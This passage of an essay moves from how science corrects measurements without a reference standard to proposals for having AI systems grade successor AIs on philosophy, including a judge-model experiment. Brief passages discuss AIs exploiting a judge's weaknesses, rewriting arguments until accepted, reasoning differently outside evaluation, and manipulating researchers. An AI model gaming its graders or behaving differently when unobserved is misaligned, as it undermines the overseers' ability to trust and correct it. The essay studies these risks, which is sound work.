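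In self-correction, the results change the system that produced them, as when people used thermoscopes to correct judgments made by touch. Chang compares this to his scratched glasses, which let him see well enough to notice the scratches on them.

Another of his examples shows why the process can work. Daniel Fahrenheit wanted to know the temperature of a mixture of two fluids, but the vessel's own temperature affected the result. To avoid this, the vessel should start at the temperature of the mixture, which is what he was trying to find. Chang's solution is to start the vessel halfway between the temperatures of the two fluids, measure the mixture, set the vessel to that temperature and repeat the experiment.

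Suppose the fluids are at 0 and 100 degrees, and the mixture would be at 60 without a vessel. If the vessel contributes a tenth of the final temperature and starts at 50, the mixture comes out at 0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 50 = 59. In the second experiment the vessel starts at 59, and the result is 59.9. The third gives 59.99. The experimenter approaches the right answer without knowing it in advance, because each round keeps only a tenth of the previous error. But if her thermometer always reads 2 degrees too high, her results will approach 62 in the same way, because repeating the procedure doesn't correct the thermometer.

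Chang counts as progress any improvement in a feature that people generally recognize as an epistemic virtue, such as precision, consistency, simplicity or explanatory power. He doesn't claim that iteration leads to truth. Truth may be the ultimate aim of science, he writes, but if progress is to be something people can assess, "it cannot mean closer approach to the truth". In the podcast interview he describes convergence as stability, which gives scientists something to build on. He also accepts that iteration can fail, and gives alchemists' attempts to make gold as an example. When psychiatrists worried that their diagnostic categories might be stuck at a stable but inferior solution, he advised them not to "knock local minima so much".

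Chang's argument is convincing about what scientists can use as a test, since they can't compare a reading directly with the true temperature. But it doesn't show that they aren't approaching the truth. In the mixing example, the experimenter with a good thermometer is getting closer to 60 whether or not she can prove it. And in some cases people can establish an absolute value by comparison alone, which is more than his argument suggests.

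### Three plates

Engineers need very flat metal or stone plates as references for measurement. A machinist can make one without a flat surface to copy by rubbing plates together with a fine abrasive between them, which wears away the high spots where they touch. *The Whitworth Three Plates Method* (Weinhoffer, 2017) credits this method to the English engineer Joseph Whitworth.

Two plates are not enough, because they will eventually fit together but one may be domed and the other hollow. Let a and b be the heights of the two plates' centers above their rims, so that a dome is positive and a hollow is negative. The plates fit when a + b = 0, which is true if both are flat, but also if a is 8 micrometers and b is −8 micrometers.

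With a third plate, the machinist can require every pair to fit:

a + b = 0, a + c = 0, b + c = 0

The first two equations make b and c both equal to −a. The third then becomes −2a = 0, so a, b and c must all be zero. If each plate is simply domed, hollow or flat, the three plates fit in every pairing only when all of them are flat.

Suppose the red plate has a dome of 8 micrometers and the green plate has a matching hollow. The machinist rubs a blue plate on the red one, wearing down only the blue, until it also has a hollow of 8. When he puts green and blue together, they touch only at the rims, with a gap of 16 in the middle. If both rims wear equally, the plates will be flat when they fit. If instead green's rim loses 10 and blue's loses 6, green ends with a dome of 2 and blue with a hollow of 2. He then rubs red on green until red has a hollow of 2.

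The largest error has fallen from 8 to 2, and he can now rub the two hollow plates, red and blue, against each other. The error in such a pair shrinks whenever both plates wear, even unequally. Whitworth later recommended hand scraping, with a blue dye to show where the plates touch. None of this needs an answer key, because all three plates can start out curved.

Metrologists, who study measurement, have many methods for measuring accurately without a better standard. *Self-Calibration* (Evans, Hocken and Estler, 1996) surveys methods for measuring an object's shape without a reference object that someone else has calibrated.

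### Three flats, with numbers

Opticians use the same idea to measure errors without removing them. An optical flat is a piece of glass with a very flat face. When two flats face each other in an interferometer, reflected light forms bright and dark bands that show the shape of the gap between them. The measurement gives the sum of their errors, a + b, but not how much comes from each flat. If a + b is 30 nanometers, the errors could be 30 and 0, 15 and 15, or 100 and −70.

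Suppose an optician adds a third flat and gets these results:

- a + b = 30
- a + c = 10
- b + c = −20

Adding the three measured sums gives 2(a + b + c) = 20, so a + b + c = 10. Subtracting each measured sum from 10 gives the error of the flat that wasn't in that pair. The errors are therefore a = 30, b = 0 and c = −20 nanometers. The second flat's center is level with its rim, although the optician had no perfect flat to compare it with.

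This works because face-to-face comparison gives a sum. But an ordinary judgment that one thing is better than another depends only on the difference between them, as in the Bradley–Terry model, so no number of such judgments can determine where zero is.

### Errors that no comparison can see

The three-plate method can also miss an error. Suppose each square plate has a slight twist, so that two opposite corners are 5 micrometers high and the other two are 5 micrometers low. Turning one plate over onto another swaps left and right, so each high corner meets a low one and the plates fit perfectly. A third plate with the same twist fits both, so the machinist wrongly concludes that all three are flat.

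He can find the error by turning one plate by 90 degrees. High corners then meet high corners and low ones meet low ones, which leaves a mismatch of 10 micrometers at each corner. The twist has a height of kxy at the point (x, y). Turning the second plate over changes x to −x, so it contributes −kxy and the two twists cancel. A quarter turn reverses the sign of one twist, so they add instead.

The equations show why the third plate didn't help. If the twists are a, b and c, the three pairings measure a − b, a − c and b − c. The third result is the second minus the first, so the machinist has only two independent comparisons for three unknowns. Twists of 5, 5 and 5 give the same results as 0, 0 and 0.

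A quarter turn also leaves some errors hidden. Ai and Wyant, in *Absolute testing of flats decomposed to even and odd functions*, treat this kind of error as a sum of waves around a circle on the flat. A 90-degree turn exposes the waves that repeat 2, 6 or 10 times around the circle, but those that repeat 4 or 8 times look the same after the turn. A 45-degree turn exposes the 4-fold wave, and a 22.5-degree turn exposes the 8-fold one. Their procedure uses eight measurements, and its smallest turn is 45 degrees, so it misses the 8-fold wave. They accept this because such fine waves are generally small on smooth surfaces.

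The instrument can also be wrong. If the interferometer adds 4 nanometers to every sum, the optician will calculate errors of 32, 2 and −18 instead of 30, 0 and −20. Measuring more flats can't separate the instrument's error from the flats' errors, because adding 2 to every flat's error changes every sum by the same amount as adding 4 to the instrument's error. This is true even with four flats, which allow six pairings for only five unknowns (the errors of the four flats and the instrument).

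| Possible error | Each pairing measures | Unknowns | Independent results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domes, three plates | a + b | 3 | 3 |
| Twists, three plates | a − b | 3 | 2 |
| Twists, with one pairing repeated after a quarter turn | a − b, and once a + b | 3 | 3 |
| Domes and an instrument error e, three plates | a + b + e | 4 | 3 |
| Domes and an instrument error e, four plates | a + b + e | 5 | 4 |

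Anyone who relies on comparisons can apply the same check by listing everything that could be wrong and what each comparison measures, then counting only the comparisons whose results don't follow from the others. If there are fewer of these than unknowns, some combination of errors will leave every result unchanged. The next step is to identify that combination and look for a comparison that would reveal it, as the quarter turn revealed the twist. The check covers only the errors on the list, so a machinist who has never thought of twists will count three unknowns and three results and wrongly conclude that the comparisons are enough.

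### The kilogram

From 1889 to 2019, the kilogram was defined as the mass of a single platinum–iridium cylinder in a vault near Paris. Metrologists made official copies and occasionally compared them with the cylinder. By about 1990, the copies had gained an average of roughly 50 micrograms relative to the cylinder, or 5 parts in 100 million.

A balance measures only the difference between two masses. The prototype could have lost 50 micrograms while the copies stayed the same, the copies could have gained 50, or both could have gained mass, the copies by more. By definition the prototype still weighed exactly one kilogram, so officially the copies had changed. If the prototype had lost material, the mass of everything else in the universe, measured in kilograms, would have increased slightly. Having multiple copies didn't settle the question, since they were made of the same alloy and could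 all have changed for the same reason.

In 2019 metrologists replaced the cylinder with a definition based on the Planck constant, a constant of quantum physics. They fixed its value at exactly 6.62607015 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. A laboratory can now measure mass with a Kibble balance, which offsets an object's weight with an electromagnetic force and relates the result to the Planck constant. A laboratory can also use a nearly perfect silicon sphere, calculating the number of atoms in it from their spacing. Before the change, metrologists required the two methods to agree to within a few parts in 100 million.

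The redefinition is a good example of self-correction. Scientists used the old kilogram to measure the Planck constant, then fixed the constant at the value they had found, so the kilogram stayed practically the same. They can now use the constant to weigh the old prototype, and its mass may differ from one kilogram. But they can't use it to find out which cylinders changed before 2019, because nobody had weighed them by these methods in 1889. The new definition also relies on the Planck constant staying the same, though physicists have much better reasons to expect a fundamental constant to stay the same than a metal cylinder.

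### Coherence and the world

Chang's account is a form of coherentism, the view that beliefs are justified by how well they support one another and don't need a foundation that is certain in itself. Other coherentists treat measurement similarly. Eran Tal studied the world's official time, which metrologists calculate afterwards as a weighted average of many atomic clocks, giving more weight to clocks that have agreed well with past averages. Tal argues that the stability of official time can't be divided into a part due to nature and a part due to the people who run the system. Chang writes that for abstract quantities such as absolute temperature, "real" values "only come into being" once scientists have worked out how to measure them.

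Isaac objects that this could leave science in the position of the captain and the watchmaker in Zanzibar. Requiring measurements to agree with the rest of science rules out small closed loops like theirs. But if agreement is the only requirement, the whole system may be "no more than a giant Zanzibar".

Isaac (2019), in *Epistemic loops and measurement realism*, accepts that measurement involves loops but argues that two of its achievements depend on what the world is like. One is convergence between methods that rely on different theories. Early in the twentieth century, Jean Perrin estimated the Avogadro constant, the number of particles in a mole of a substance, from the random motion of tiny grains in a fluid. Robert Millikan measured the electric charge of one electron using drops of oil, and the random motion that Perrin used as evidence was a nuisance to him because it disturbed the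 drops. Physicists already knew the charge of a mole of electrons, about 96,500 coulombs. Dividing that by the modern value for one electron, 1.602 × 10⁻¹⁹ coulombs, gives an Avogadro constant of about 6.02 × 10²³.

The other achievement is precision. Astronomers could make Pluto fit their classification by changing the definition of a planet, but a scientist who uses numbers can't adjust the distances between them. Regnault's readings of 360.5 and 354 were 6.5 degrees apart whatever he thought about heat. If nature were unstable at the point where they measured it, scientists couldn't bring repeated results closer together by agreeing with each other. Isaac concludes that successful measurements identify fixed points in the world, such as the boiling point of water, and the distances between them, even if scientists are wrong about what temperature is. This claim is more modest than the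 claim that whole theories are approximately true.

Coherentists can reply that their system was never closed, because the readings are part of what has to fit together and scientists don't choose them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science*, most philosophers who write about measurement agree that it involves interaction with a concrete system. But coherentists deny that anyone can also compare the final result with the quantity itself. Bas van Fraassen says that this would take a "god-like view" of nature, theory and measurement, each seen separately from the others.

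This reply answers the charge that coherence has nothing to do with the world, but it leaves open how much the world contributes. Isaac is right that close agreement needs something stable, but that stable thing may not be what the scientists think they are measuring. For example, three identically twisted plates will fit together precisely every time because metal holds its shape, even though none of them is flat.

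Thomson's two scales also make it harder to treat the distances between fixed points as simple facts about nature. Neither scale depends on a particular material, and scientists can number both so that ice melts at 0 and water boils at 100. But an oven at 200 degrees on an air thermometer is at about 200 on the second scale and, by Thomson's calculation, about 180 on the first. The boiling point and the oven's temperature are equally stable on both scales, but they are about 100 degrees apart on the second and 80 on the first, so the distance depends on which definition scientists adopt. Thomson described the assumption that led to the second scale as "more convenient".

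## Proposals to have each AI judge the next, and the objections

Regnault and Thomson could argue about temperature scales, but neither could choose what a thermometer would read. Many other questions have no comparable instrument for checking answers. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, call a question conceptual if nobody has realistic access to the true answer or an accepted method for finding it, but people can still make progress by weighing arguments. One example is whether utilitarianism is the best moral theory. The definition excludes whether a chemical causes cancer, because researchers know how to find out.

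Carlsmith, in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (2026), points out that nobody can check a long-range forecast today, but people can grade older or shorter-range forecasts to see which ways of thinking work. Ethics never produces outcomes to grade against, and although philosophers may come to agree, they could all be mistaken. Research strategy lies somewhere between forecasting and ethics.

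### The escalating ladder

Matthew Adelstein, who blogs as Bentham's Bulldog, proposes an "escalating ladder" for such questions in *Can AI do philosophy?* (2026), a post he wrote as a visiting scholar at the research group Forethought. Human philosophers would first grade AIs on how well they reason, and developers would modify the AIs to earn better grades. Once some AIs were better at philosophy than most philosophers, they would grade the next generation, which would grade the one after it, and so on.

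The plan works only if people and AIs can recognize better philosophy than they can produce. Bentham's Bulldog gives the example of the moral philosopher Derek Parfit, whose work many readers can recognize as very good although they couldn't have written it. This example probably makes recognition look easier than it is. Today's readers have decades of other philosophers' replies to Parfit to draw on, while a grader on the ladder would have to judge new work without that help. A commenter on the post at Forethought found the premise "not at all obvious". According to Forethought's summary of a podcast with Adelstein, the interviewer, Fin Moorhouse, also doubted that repeated self-evaluation works well enough for the plan to succeed.

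How far this process can go depends on how the graders' advantage changes as they improve. Suppose philosophers are at level 100, and any grader can reliably judge work up to 10 levels above its own. The first AIs then reach 110, the second generation 120 and the tenth 200. But if the margin halves each time, from 10 to 5 to 2.5, every generation stays below 120. Bentham's Bulldog accepts that the advantage might run out, but thinks it would be a bit surprising if it stopped abruptly. However, a gradual decline like the halving in this example would also limit progress.

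Errors could also build up, because each generation of winners supplies the next judges. This happened in the earlier worked model when developers kept refitting the judge. By the tenth generation, the philosophers who started the process would have no direct way to notice the buildup, because they might no longer be able to follow the work.

Bentham's Bulldog wants graders to judge how well a position is argued, not whether they agree with it, so a utilitarian should give high marks to a well-argued case against utilitarianism. People seem able to do this to some extent. Cooper and colleagues had several people rate critiques of philosophical arguments and then discuss their ratings. The raters came to agree closely on the strength of one critique, even though they held opposite views about whether its conclusion was right.

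But grades for reasoning don't determine which conclusion to accept. Bentham's Bulldog worries that the ideal Kantian philosopher might be neither better nor worse than the ideal utilitarian, in which case the ladder could produce ever more skillful versions of both. He replies that people already know things that neither logic nor observation settles, such as that the universe is billions of years old and didn't appear five minutes ago with fake evidence of a past. Whatever gave people this knowledge might work for AIs too. The reply is reasonable, but almost everyone agrees with its example, and the ladder is meant for questions on which careful people disagree.

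He also suggests training several AIs separately and trusting the conclusions they share, but AIs that learned from much the same human writing may share its errors. He sees about a 60% chance that people could in principle build AIs that discover, by any method, the right answers to important moral questions. He thinks AIs would probably at least get closer to those answers than humans do.

### Shulman's proposal

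Arguably the most promising plan, according to Bentham's Bulldog, comes from Carl Shulman, who researches the effects of advanced AI. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he said that people tend to overlook how AI could extend advanced knowledge to subjects they now treat as matters of judgment, including history, philosophy and foreign affairs.

As Bentham's Bulldog describes the plan, developers would train several superintelligent AIs with different "epistemic constitutions", or general approaches to reasoning. One might give more weight to intuitions about particular cases, another to simple general principles, and a third to fitting the data closely. Developers would test them all on questions with answer keys, in fields such as mathematics, physical science and forecasting. They would then put the questions without answer keys to the AI that did best, and trust its answers.

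The contest has an answer key, so an AI can't win merely by impressing a judge. The weakness is that the ways of reasoning that do best on checkable questions may not do best on uncheckable ones.

Suppose developers build eight AIs, one for each combination of three settings that have two options each. The first setting controls how strongly an AI prefers simple theories, the second how far it trusts expert opinion, and the third how much weight it gives to moral intuitions about particular cases. If the third setting has no effect on proofs or forecasts, the AIs form four pairs, and the two AIs in each pair get the same score. The test can identify the best pair, but the two AIs in that pair may disagree about whether it is wrong to kill one person to save five.

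Bentham's Bulldog acknowledges this problem, writing that good moral reasoning may not lead to the right view unless it starts from the right intuitions. But he thinks the plan gives about as much assurance as anyone can get. In the discussion at Forethought, one reader replied that people could do more, for instance by asking whether the AIs' philosophical norms seem plausible in their own right. In another comment, a reader suggested adding questions whose answers can't be checked but that people are already confident about.

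Adding such questions would separate some of the tied pairs, but it would make human confidence the answer key. Aristotle believed that some people are slaves by nature, and a test written by confident Athenians might have rejected an AI that denied this. Shulman's assumption is much safer for research strategy, where an AI that has predicted the results of many past projects has shown at least some of the skill needed to choose the next one. It is weakest for ethics, where no score on checkable questions measures whether an AI's starting intuitions are right.

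### Plausible answers that depend on the starting point

Any plan that trains AIs to give answers people find plausible faces a more general objection. People who start out confused about philosophy can come to find incompatible philosophies highly plausible, depending on where they begin. Analytic, continental and non-Western philosophers have developed very different traditions, and each seems convincing to many thoughtful people who learned it. An AI could therefore become very good at producing plausible philosophy without getting closer to the truth.

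The ladder's result might depend on who graded the first AIs. If utilitarians started one ladder and Kantians another, each generation might approve of the next while the two ladders' conclusions grew further apart. Developers could check for this by starting ladders from several traditions. If the ladders reached incompatible conclusions, at most one could be right. Convergence would be encouraging, though less so if all the AIs had learned from the same texts.

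Critics who make this objection would rather train AIs without directly rewarding plausibility, using a method that there is independent reason to expect will make them good at philosophy. People would then use plausibility only to catch errors. Defenders of the usual approach reply that rewarding plausibility is hard to separate from using it to catch errors, because even a person thinking alone keeps the ideas that seem good to her. They think the problem comes mostly from a gap in ability between whoever produces the ideas and whoever judges them.

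It matters how hard an AI searches for something the judge will accept, even though the defenders are right that nobody can avoid relying on plausibility altogether. Suppose a reader accepts 90% of sound arguments and 5% of unsound ones. If an AI that wasn't trained to please her produces sound arguments half the time, an argument she accepts has a 95% chance of being sound. Suppose another AI keeps rewriting an unsound argument until she accepts it. If each version has an independent 5% chance of being accepted, the AI has a 99.4% chance of succeeding within 100 versions, so her acceptance is almost no evidence that the argument is sound.

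Ideally, people would first solve metaphilosophy by working out what philosophical reasoning is and why it works. But metaphilosophy has no answer key either, so solving it would require the kind of judgment that is in doubt. Wei Dai, who has written about metaphilosophy and is pessimistic about AI philosophy, wants more philosophers to make such problems understandable to AI researchers.

### Philosophy that people would endorse

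Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but wrote the essay in a personal capacity, thinks some of these questions may have no objectively correct answer. He describes philosophy as partly a way of extending concepts to unfamiliar cases. A philosopher might propose that knowledge is justified true belief, compare this with intuitions about odd cases, and revise the definition or the intuitions until they agree. Philosophers call the result reflective equilibrium, and two careful people can reach different equilibria. For example, Carlsmith doubts there is a single correct way to extend existing moral practices to the use of pigs in medical experiments.

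He therefore wants AIs to do "human-like philosophy", the kind that humans would endorse on reflection. If moral truths don't depend on people, human graders are imperfect instruments for detecting them, as touch was for temperature, but the graders' own values help to define what people would endorse on reflection. Graders can still be wrong about that, because a verdict someone gives after ten minutes may not be the one she would reach after years of thought. Different people might also endorse different conclusions however long they reflected, so developers would have to decide whose reflection counts.

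Carlsmith separates the capability to do this kind of philosophy from the disposition to do it. He expects sufficiently advanced AIs to have the capability, since a superintelligence could work out how people would extend their concepts. He worries more that it would know this but reason differently when it acted. Good examination grades wouldn't rule that out, so the ladder would need evidence about how its AIs reason outside the examination.

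Manipulation is his main example of a question that AIs can't simply refer back to people. Suppose an AI asks someone whether a certain way of talking to her would be manipulative. If it can predict that she will say yes to one description of the situation and no to another, it largely chooses her answer by choosing the description. A ladder has the same problem if the AIs trying to get good grades can predict how each way of presenting their work will affect the grader.

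To build AIs that do human-like philosophy, Carlsmith would collect excellent examples of human reasoning, preferably not only from academic papers but also from people who had to extend a principle to a real case. He would start with the best available human graders, then add AI assistance for work that people can't judge alone. He would also let AIs reflect on and perhaps modify their own views in a contained setting, to see where they end up, and use tools that help researchers inspect how an AI reached its conclusions. The last two methods could reveal faults that a grader who saw only the finished argument would miss.

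He doesn't think people need to solve all of philosophy before building advanced AI. Killing people and lying about one's motives are easy to recognize as unacceptable, and people make philosophical mistakes all the time without causing a catastrophe. He suggests first building AIs that are safe in these obvious ways, then using them to help with the harder questions. But the question of manipulation may be too urgent to postpone, because the AIs helping with this research could already be able to manipulate the researchers.

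### Preferences that run in circles

A series of AIs that each judge the next could also go in circles, because even sensible verdicts can be intransitive. For example, a judge that compares essays on clarity, rigor and originality, and prefers whichever wins on at least two, could prefer essay A to B, B to C, and C to A.

| Essay | Clarity | Rigor | Originality |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1st | 2nd | 3rd |
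| B | 3rd | 1st | 2nd |
| C | 2nd | 3rd | 1st |

B beats A on rigor and originality, C beats B on clarity and originality, and A beats C on clarity and rigor.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed a way to handle such cases in Arbital's *Optimizing with comparisons*. He thinks people find it much easier to compare two options than to score one on its own, so he wanted a method that still works when comparisons form a cycle. Let C(x, y) be a number from −1 to 1 that is positive if the judge prefers x to y, with C(y, x) = −C(x, y). Christiano treats the comparison as a game in which one player picks x, the other picks y, and the first wins C(x, y) from the second. The solution, the minimax equilibrium, is a way of choosing that no opponent can beat on average.

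If every win among the three essays counts as 1, the equilibrium is to choose each essay a third of the time. A player who always chose A would lose every time to a player who chose B, but any essay wins as often as it loses against the equal mixture. The equilibrium also depends on the strength of the preferences. If B beat A by 0.6 and the other two wins were by 0.2, the equilibrium would be to choose C 60% of the time and A and B 20% each.

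Christiano concludes that training methods that compare each option with a sample of the current ones reach this equilibrium if they settle at all. An essay that lost to all three of the others would drop out. Each remaining essay has some advantage over any rival. For example, B beats A, but A does better than B against C.

Christiano considers this good enough for most of the AI behavior he has in mind, where several options may be acceptable. It is less useful for finding the truth, because if A, B and C were incompatible answers to the same question, the equilibrium would still produce each one a third of the time, although at most one could be right.

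### A judge trained on expert ratings

Researchers have started to test something like the first step, in which human experts teach an AI what good reasoning looks like. Emery Cooper and colleagues collected ratings of 951 critiques of argumentative texts on subjects including ethics, decision theory and AI safety. Raters gave each critique an overall score from 0 to 1 and separate scores for qualities such as correctness and clarity. Cooper rated 946 of the critiques, and five other people rated fewer.

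In one text, a moral conclusion is supposed to follow from facts alone. The premises are that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie ought to marry Madeline and that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, and the conclusion is that Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". Three raters scored this critique 0, 0 and 0.05, because the premise is only about what she believes. Claude Opus 4, a model that Anthropic released in 2025, gave it 0.9 and called it "devastating". A better critique is that the moral claim enters with the second premise, which implies that her moral beliefs are true. The raters scored that one between 0.95 and 1.

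In a test on 52 critiques, the raters sometimes disagreed at first, so they spent seven or eight hours discussing their ratings, with instructions not to change a score merely because others disagreed. Afterwards, most large disagreements had shrunk to 0.3 or less, but three remained large. Most of the initial disagreements came from different readings of the texts, which discussion can often clear up. But the raters were a small group of collaborators, and Cooper and colleagues accept that other raters might have produced different results. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) describes a version of the dataset with 763 critiques of 287 texts, which uses the ratings of one reference rater.

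A 2026 experiment, *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, used ratings from the dataset to train Qwen 3.6-27B, a fairly small language model. The researchers asked the model to rate each critique with a digit from 0 to 9 and averaged the digits, weighting each by the probability the model gave it. They trained the model to put most of its probability on digits near the expert's rating. If they had trained only the average, the model could have matched a middling rating by splitting its probability between 0 and 9.

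The test used critiques kept out of the model's training. For each pair of critiques of the same text, a judge that ranks them in the wrong order gets a penalty equal to the difference between the expert's ratings. Reversing critiques rated 0.9 and 0.2 gives a penalty of 0.7, while reversing critiques rated 0.45 and 0.43 gives one of only 0.02. The error is the average penalty.

The researchers divided the data into training and test sets in five ways, and training reduced the error every time. Training closed about half the gap between the untrained model and Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model. On one division, the error fell from 0.111 to 0.076 after three passes through 343 training critiques. With longer training on only 262 critiques, the error fell to 0.053.

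Most of the improvement came from recognizing bad critiques. On one test set, the researchers looked at the critiques the expert had rated 0.1 or lower.

| Author of the bad critique | Number | Untrained judge's average score | Untrained judge scored 0.9 or more | Trained judge scored 0.9 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI model | 58 | 0.72 | 29% | 0% |
| Human | 42 | 0.62 | 10% | 0% |

The untrained judge therefore gave top scores to about 17 worthless critiques by AI models and four by people. As the first AI grader on a ladder, it would have rewarded some of the faults philosophers most wanted to remove. The trained judge could have reached 0% just by lowering all its scores, but that wouldn't have reduced the ranking error, which depends only on the order of the scores.

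The difference between 29% and 10% may not show that the judge favors AI writing style. Cooper and colleagues had used AI judges to find difficult critiques, including some that the judges wrongly rated highly, so the model-written ones were more likely to be misleading. The trained judge could also have learned which kinds of critique tend to be bad in this dataset without learning what makes them bad. Cooper and colleagues warn that the model-written critiques are disproportionately weak, while the long ones they wrote themselves are almost always strong. To test this, the researchers reworded the critiques, and the trained judge kept its advantage. This rules out simple memorization of phrases, but the judge could still be relying on cues that survive rewording.

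The experiment is good evidence that a few hundred expert ratings can make an AI judge agree more closely with an expert on new examples. This makes the first step of the ladder look practical, at least for short critiques. But the test measures agreement with the expert, so if Cooper consistently overrates some kind of argument, a judge that copies the mistake will score better than one that corrects it. The ratings also can't show whether the judge could recognize philosophy that is better than Cooper's own, which later generations would have to do.

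The researchers haven't yet used the judge to train a model that writes arguments, let alone a second judge. They expect such a model to find many ways to exploit the judge's weaknesses without reasoning any better.

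## Whether agreement among scientists showed truth or copying

Nobody has an answer key for Cooper's ratings, but historians can check some past agreements among scientists against later, much better measurements. By that standard, scientists agreed for years on a wrong speed of light, a wrong number of human chromosomes and a kind of ray that doesn't exist.

### The speed of light

The physicist Albert Michelson measured the speed of light by bouncing it from a rotating mirror to a fixed mirror and back. The rotating mirror turns slightly while the light travels, which displaces the returning image, and the size of the displacement gives the speed. In 1929 Michelson began a more ambitious version in California. He died early in the experiment, but Francis Pease and Fred Pearson finished it, collected almost 3,000 readings and published the result in 1935. Other physicists then used a different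 method, varying the brightness of a beam in a regular rhythm, sending the light down two paths of different lengths, and comparing the timing electrically.

In 1942 Raymond Birge, an American physicist who compiled recommended values of physical constants, combined these and other results into a standard value. The table's figures come from Isaac, and the last column compares them with the current value for the speed of light, 299,792.458 km/s, which the Particle Data Group (2025) lists as exact.

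| Result | Speed (km/s) | Stated uncertainty | Error as a multiple of the uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michelson, Pease and Pearson, 1935 | 299,774 | 6 | 3.1 |
| Anderson, 1937 | 299,771 | 15 | 1.4 |
| Hüttel, 1940 | 299,771 | 10 | 2.1 |
| Anderson, 1941 | 299,776 | 14 | 1.2 |
| Birge's recommended value, 1942 | 299,776 | 4 | 4.1 |
| Essen, 1947 | 299,793 | 9 | 0.1 |
| Bergstrand, 1949 | 299,796 | 2 | 1.8 |
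| Aslakson, 1949 | 299,792.4 | 2.4 | 0.0 |
| Bergstrand, 1950 | 299,792.7 | 0.25 | 1.0 |
| Official value, 1957 | 299,792.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

The early results all err in the same direction, and they agree with one another too well. If the first four had been independent and their uncertainties correct, they would have agreed this closely only about 1% of the time. Birge similarly found in 1957 that eight earlier results, obtained by six investigators using four methods, agreed about twice as well as their stated errors implied.

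Birge had himself helped to produce the agreement. He had already proposed 299,776 ± 4 in 1934, partly from Pease and Pearson's preliminary data. He also calculated the ±6 in the table, by dividing Pease and Pearson's readings into a tight cluster of good ones and a wide scatter of bad ones and taking the uncertainty from the good ones. The spread of all the readings is about 13. If that were used as the uncertainty, today's value would be less than one and a half uncertainties from their result. Time magazine had also reported that Pease and Pearson found systematic variations in their measurements, large enough to make people ask whether the speed of light was constant.

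Anderson and Hüttel originally published 299,764 and 299,768. The table shows their results after a correction, suggested by Birge, for how air slows a varying beam. The correction was sound and moved both values closer to the truth, but also closer to Michelson's, so a sound correction can make agreement look stronger than it originally was.

During the Second World War, British and American forces guided aircraft by radar. A ground station sends a signal to the aircraft, times its return and multiplies half that time by the speed of light to get the distance. If the speed used is 16.5 km/s too low, the calculated distance is about 5.5 meters too short for every 100 kilometers. Engineers on the British system, Oboe, found that Birge's value caused systematic discrepancies and that using 299,787.6 km/s removed most of them.

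Carl Aslakson ran into the same problem while adapting the American system, Shoran, for surveying. Its distances didn't match surveyors' ground measurements. He checked the equipment and calculations for other faults, then as a last resort calculated the speed of light from the known distances, getting 299,792.4 kilometers per second. Mary Jane Camplair at the Army Map Service had independently analyzed the discrepancy, and her correction implied 299,792.3. She also confirmed that the mismatch varied with distance. A fixed delay in the equipment would add the same error to every line, whereas a wrong speed gives an error of 5.5 meters at 100 kilometers and 22 meters at 400.

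Physicists didn't switch immediately. A survey in 1951 recommended a value between the old measurements and the new ones. The next year, Jesse DuMond and Richard Cohen left out every measurement before Aslakson's when they recalculated the constants. The wrong value had lasted about 15 years.

This case is a problem for the argument, which Isaac uses for the Avogadro constant, that agreement between different methods is evidence of truth. The rotating mirror and the electrical method had different sources of error, so a shared flaw in the equipment is unlikely to explain their agreement. But all the experimenters after Michelson knew his result. The surveyed distances were better evidence because nobody had used the speed of light to obtain them.

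### Birge's stopping rule

Birge's explanation for the agreement was that investigators stop looking for mistakes once their results are close to the accepted value. A precise experiment has many faults at first and gives a result far from that value. The investigator looks for the faults and removes them until the result is close, and then, Birge wrote, "he stops!"

Suppose the true speed of light is 299,792 km/s and the accepted value is 299,776. Three faults in an apparatus shift its result by −40, +15 and −17, so it first reads 299,750. The experimenter fixes the −40 fault, which raises the reading to 299,790, and then the +15 fault, which lowers it to 299,775. That is within 1 km/s of the accepted value, so he publishes, with the −17 fault still in place. Every repair he made was correct. If he had fixed the −17 fault first, the reading would have gone to 299,767, then to 299,807 or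 299,752 depending on which fault he fixed next, and finally to 299,792. The apparatus would then have had no faults, but because its result was 16 km/s from the accepted value, he would have kept looking for one.

Scientists can follow the rule without being dishonest, and it explains why different methods can err in the same direction. They decide whether a result is good enough by comparing it with the accepted value, so an error in that value biases their results. Physicists can prevent this with blind analysis, which hides the result from them until they have finished correcting it.

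Jeng's *A selected history of expectation bias in physics* describes a case in which one investigator's results changed after he learned what others had found. In 1915 Albert Einstein and Wander de Haas measured the g-factor, a number that relates an electron's magnetism to its rotation. Their theory predicted 1, and they got 1.02 ± 0.10. The correct value is about 2. Around the same time, the American physicist Samuel Barnett found 2.0 and 2.3 in two sets of experiments. After hearing of Einstein and de Haas's result, Barnett repeated his work and reported a value between 1.1 and 1.4.

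Birge's rule is harder to confirm for the speed of light because nobody recorded what made each experimenter stop. The results fit the rule well, but an unnoticed fault shared by several laboratories could produce the same pattern.

### How often the stated uncertainties were too small

In *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants*, Max Henrion and Baruch Fischhoff (2002) examined how well physicists had judged their own errors. They describe a particle-physics quantity that measures how far nature departs from a certain symmetry between matter and antimatter. The six measurements made before 1973 agreed reasonably well, but later, more accurate ones differ from their average by about seven standard deviations, and nothing in the experimental procedures explains the difference.

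They also plotted the published speeds of light by year. As Jeng describes the graph, the results cluster around one value for years and then jump to another, often many error bars away. For all but one of the other constants they examined, experimenters had understated their errors, and the results lay further from the correct value than the error bars implied. The exception was the one constant whose value experimenters knew in advance, the ratio between the ohm as physicists define it and the ohm as the US National Bureau of Standards maintained it. This ratio should be exactly 1 if all the calibrations are right. The results clustered around 1 suspiciously tightly. Given their error bars, the chance of such close agreement was only 1 in 200.

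A much larger study supports the first half of that finding. *Not Normal* (Bailey, 2016) compared 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities. For pairs of measurements of the same quantity, Bailey divided the difference between the two by their combined uncertainty. The table gives his results for seven physical constants, including the speed of light, and for studies in which several laboratories measured the same thing without knowing the expected answer.

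| Pair differs by more than | Expected for normal errors | Physical constants | Laboratory comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 uncertainty | 32% | 42% | 58% |
| 2 | 4.6% | 22% | 35% |
| 3 | 0.27% | 14% | 23% |
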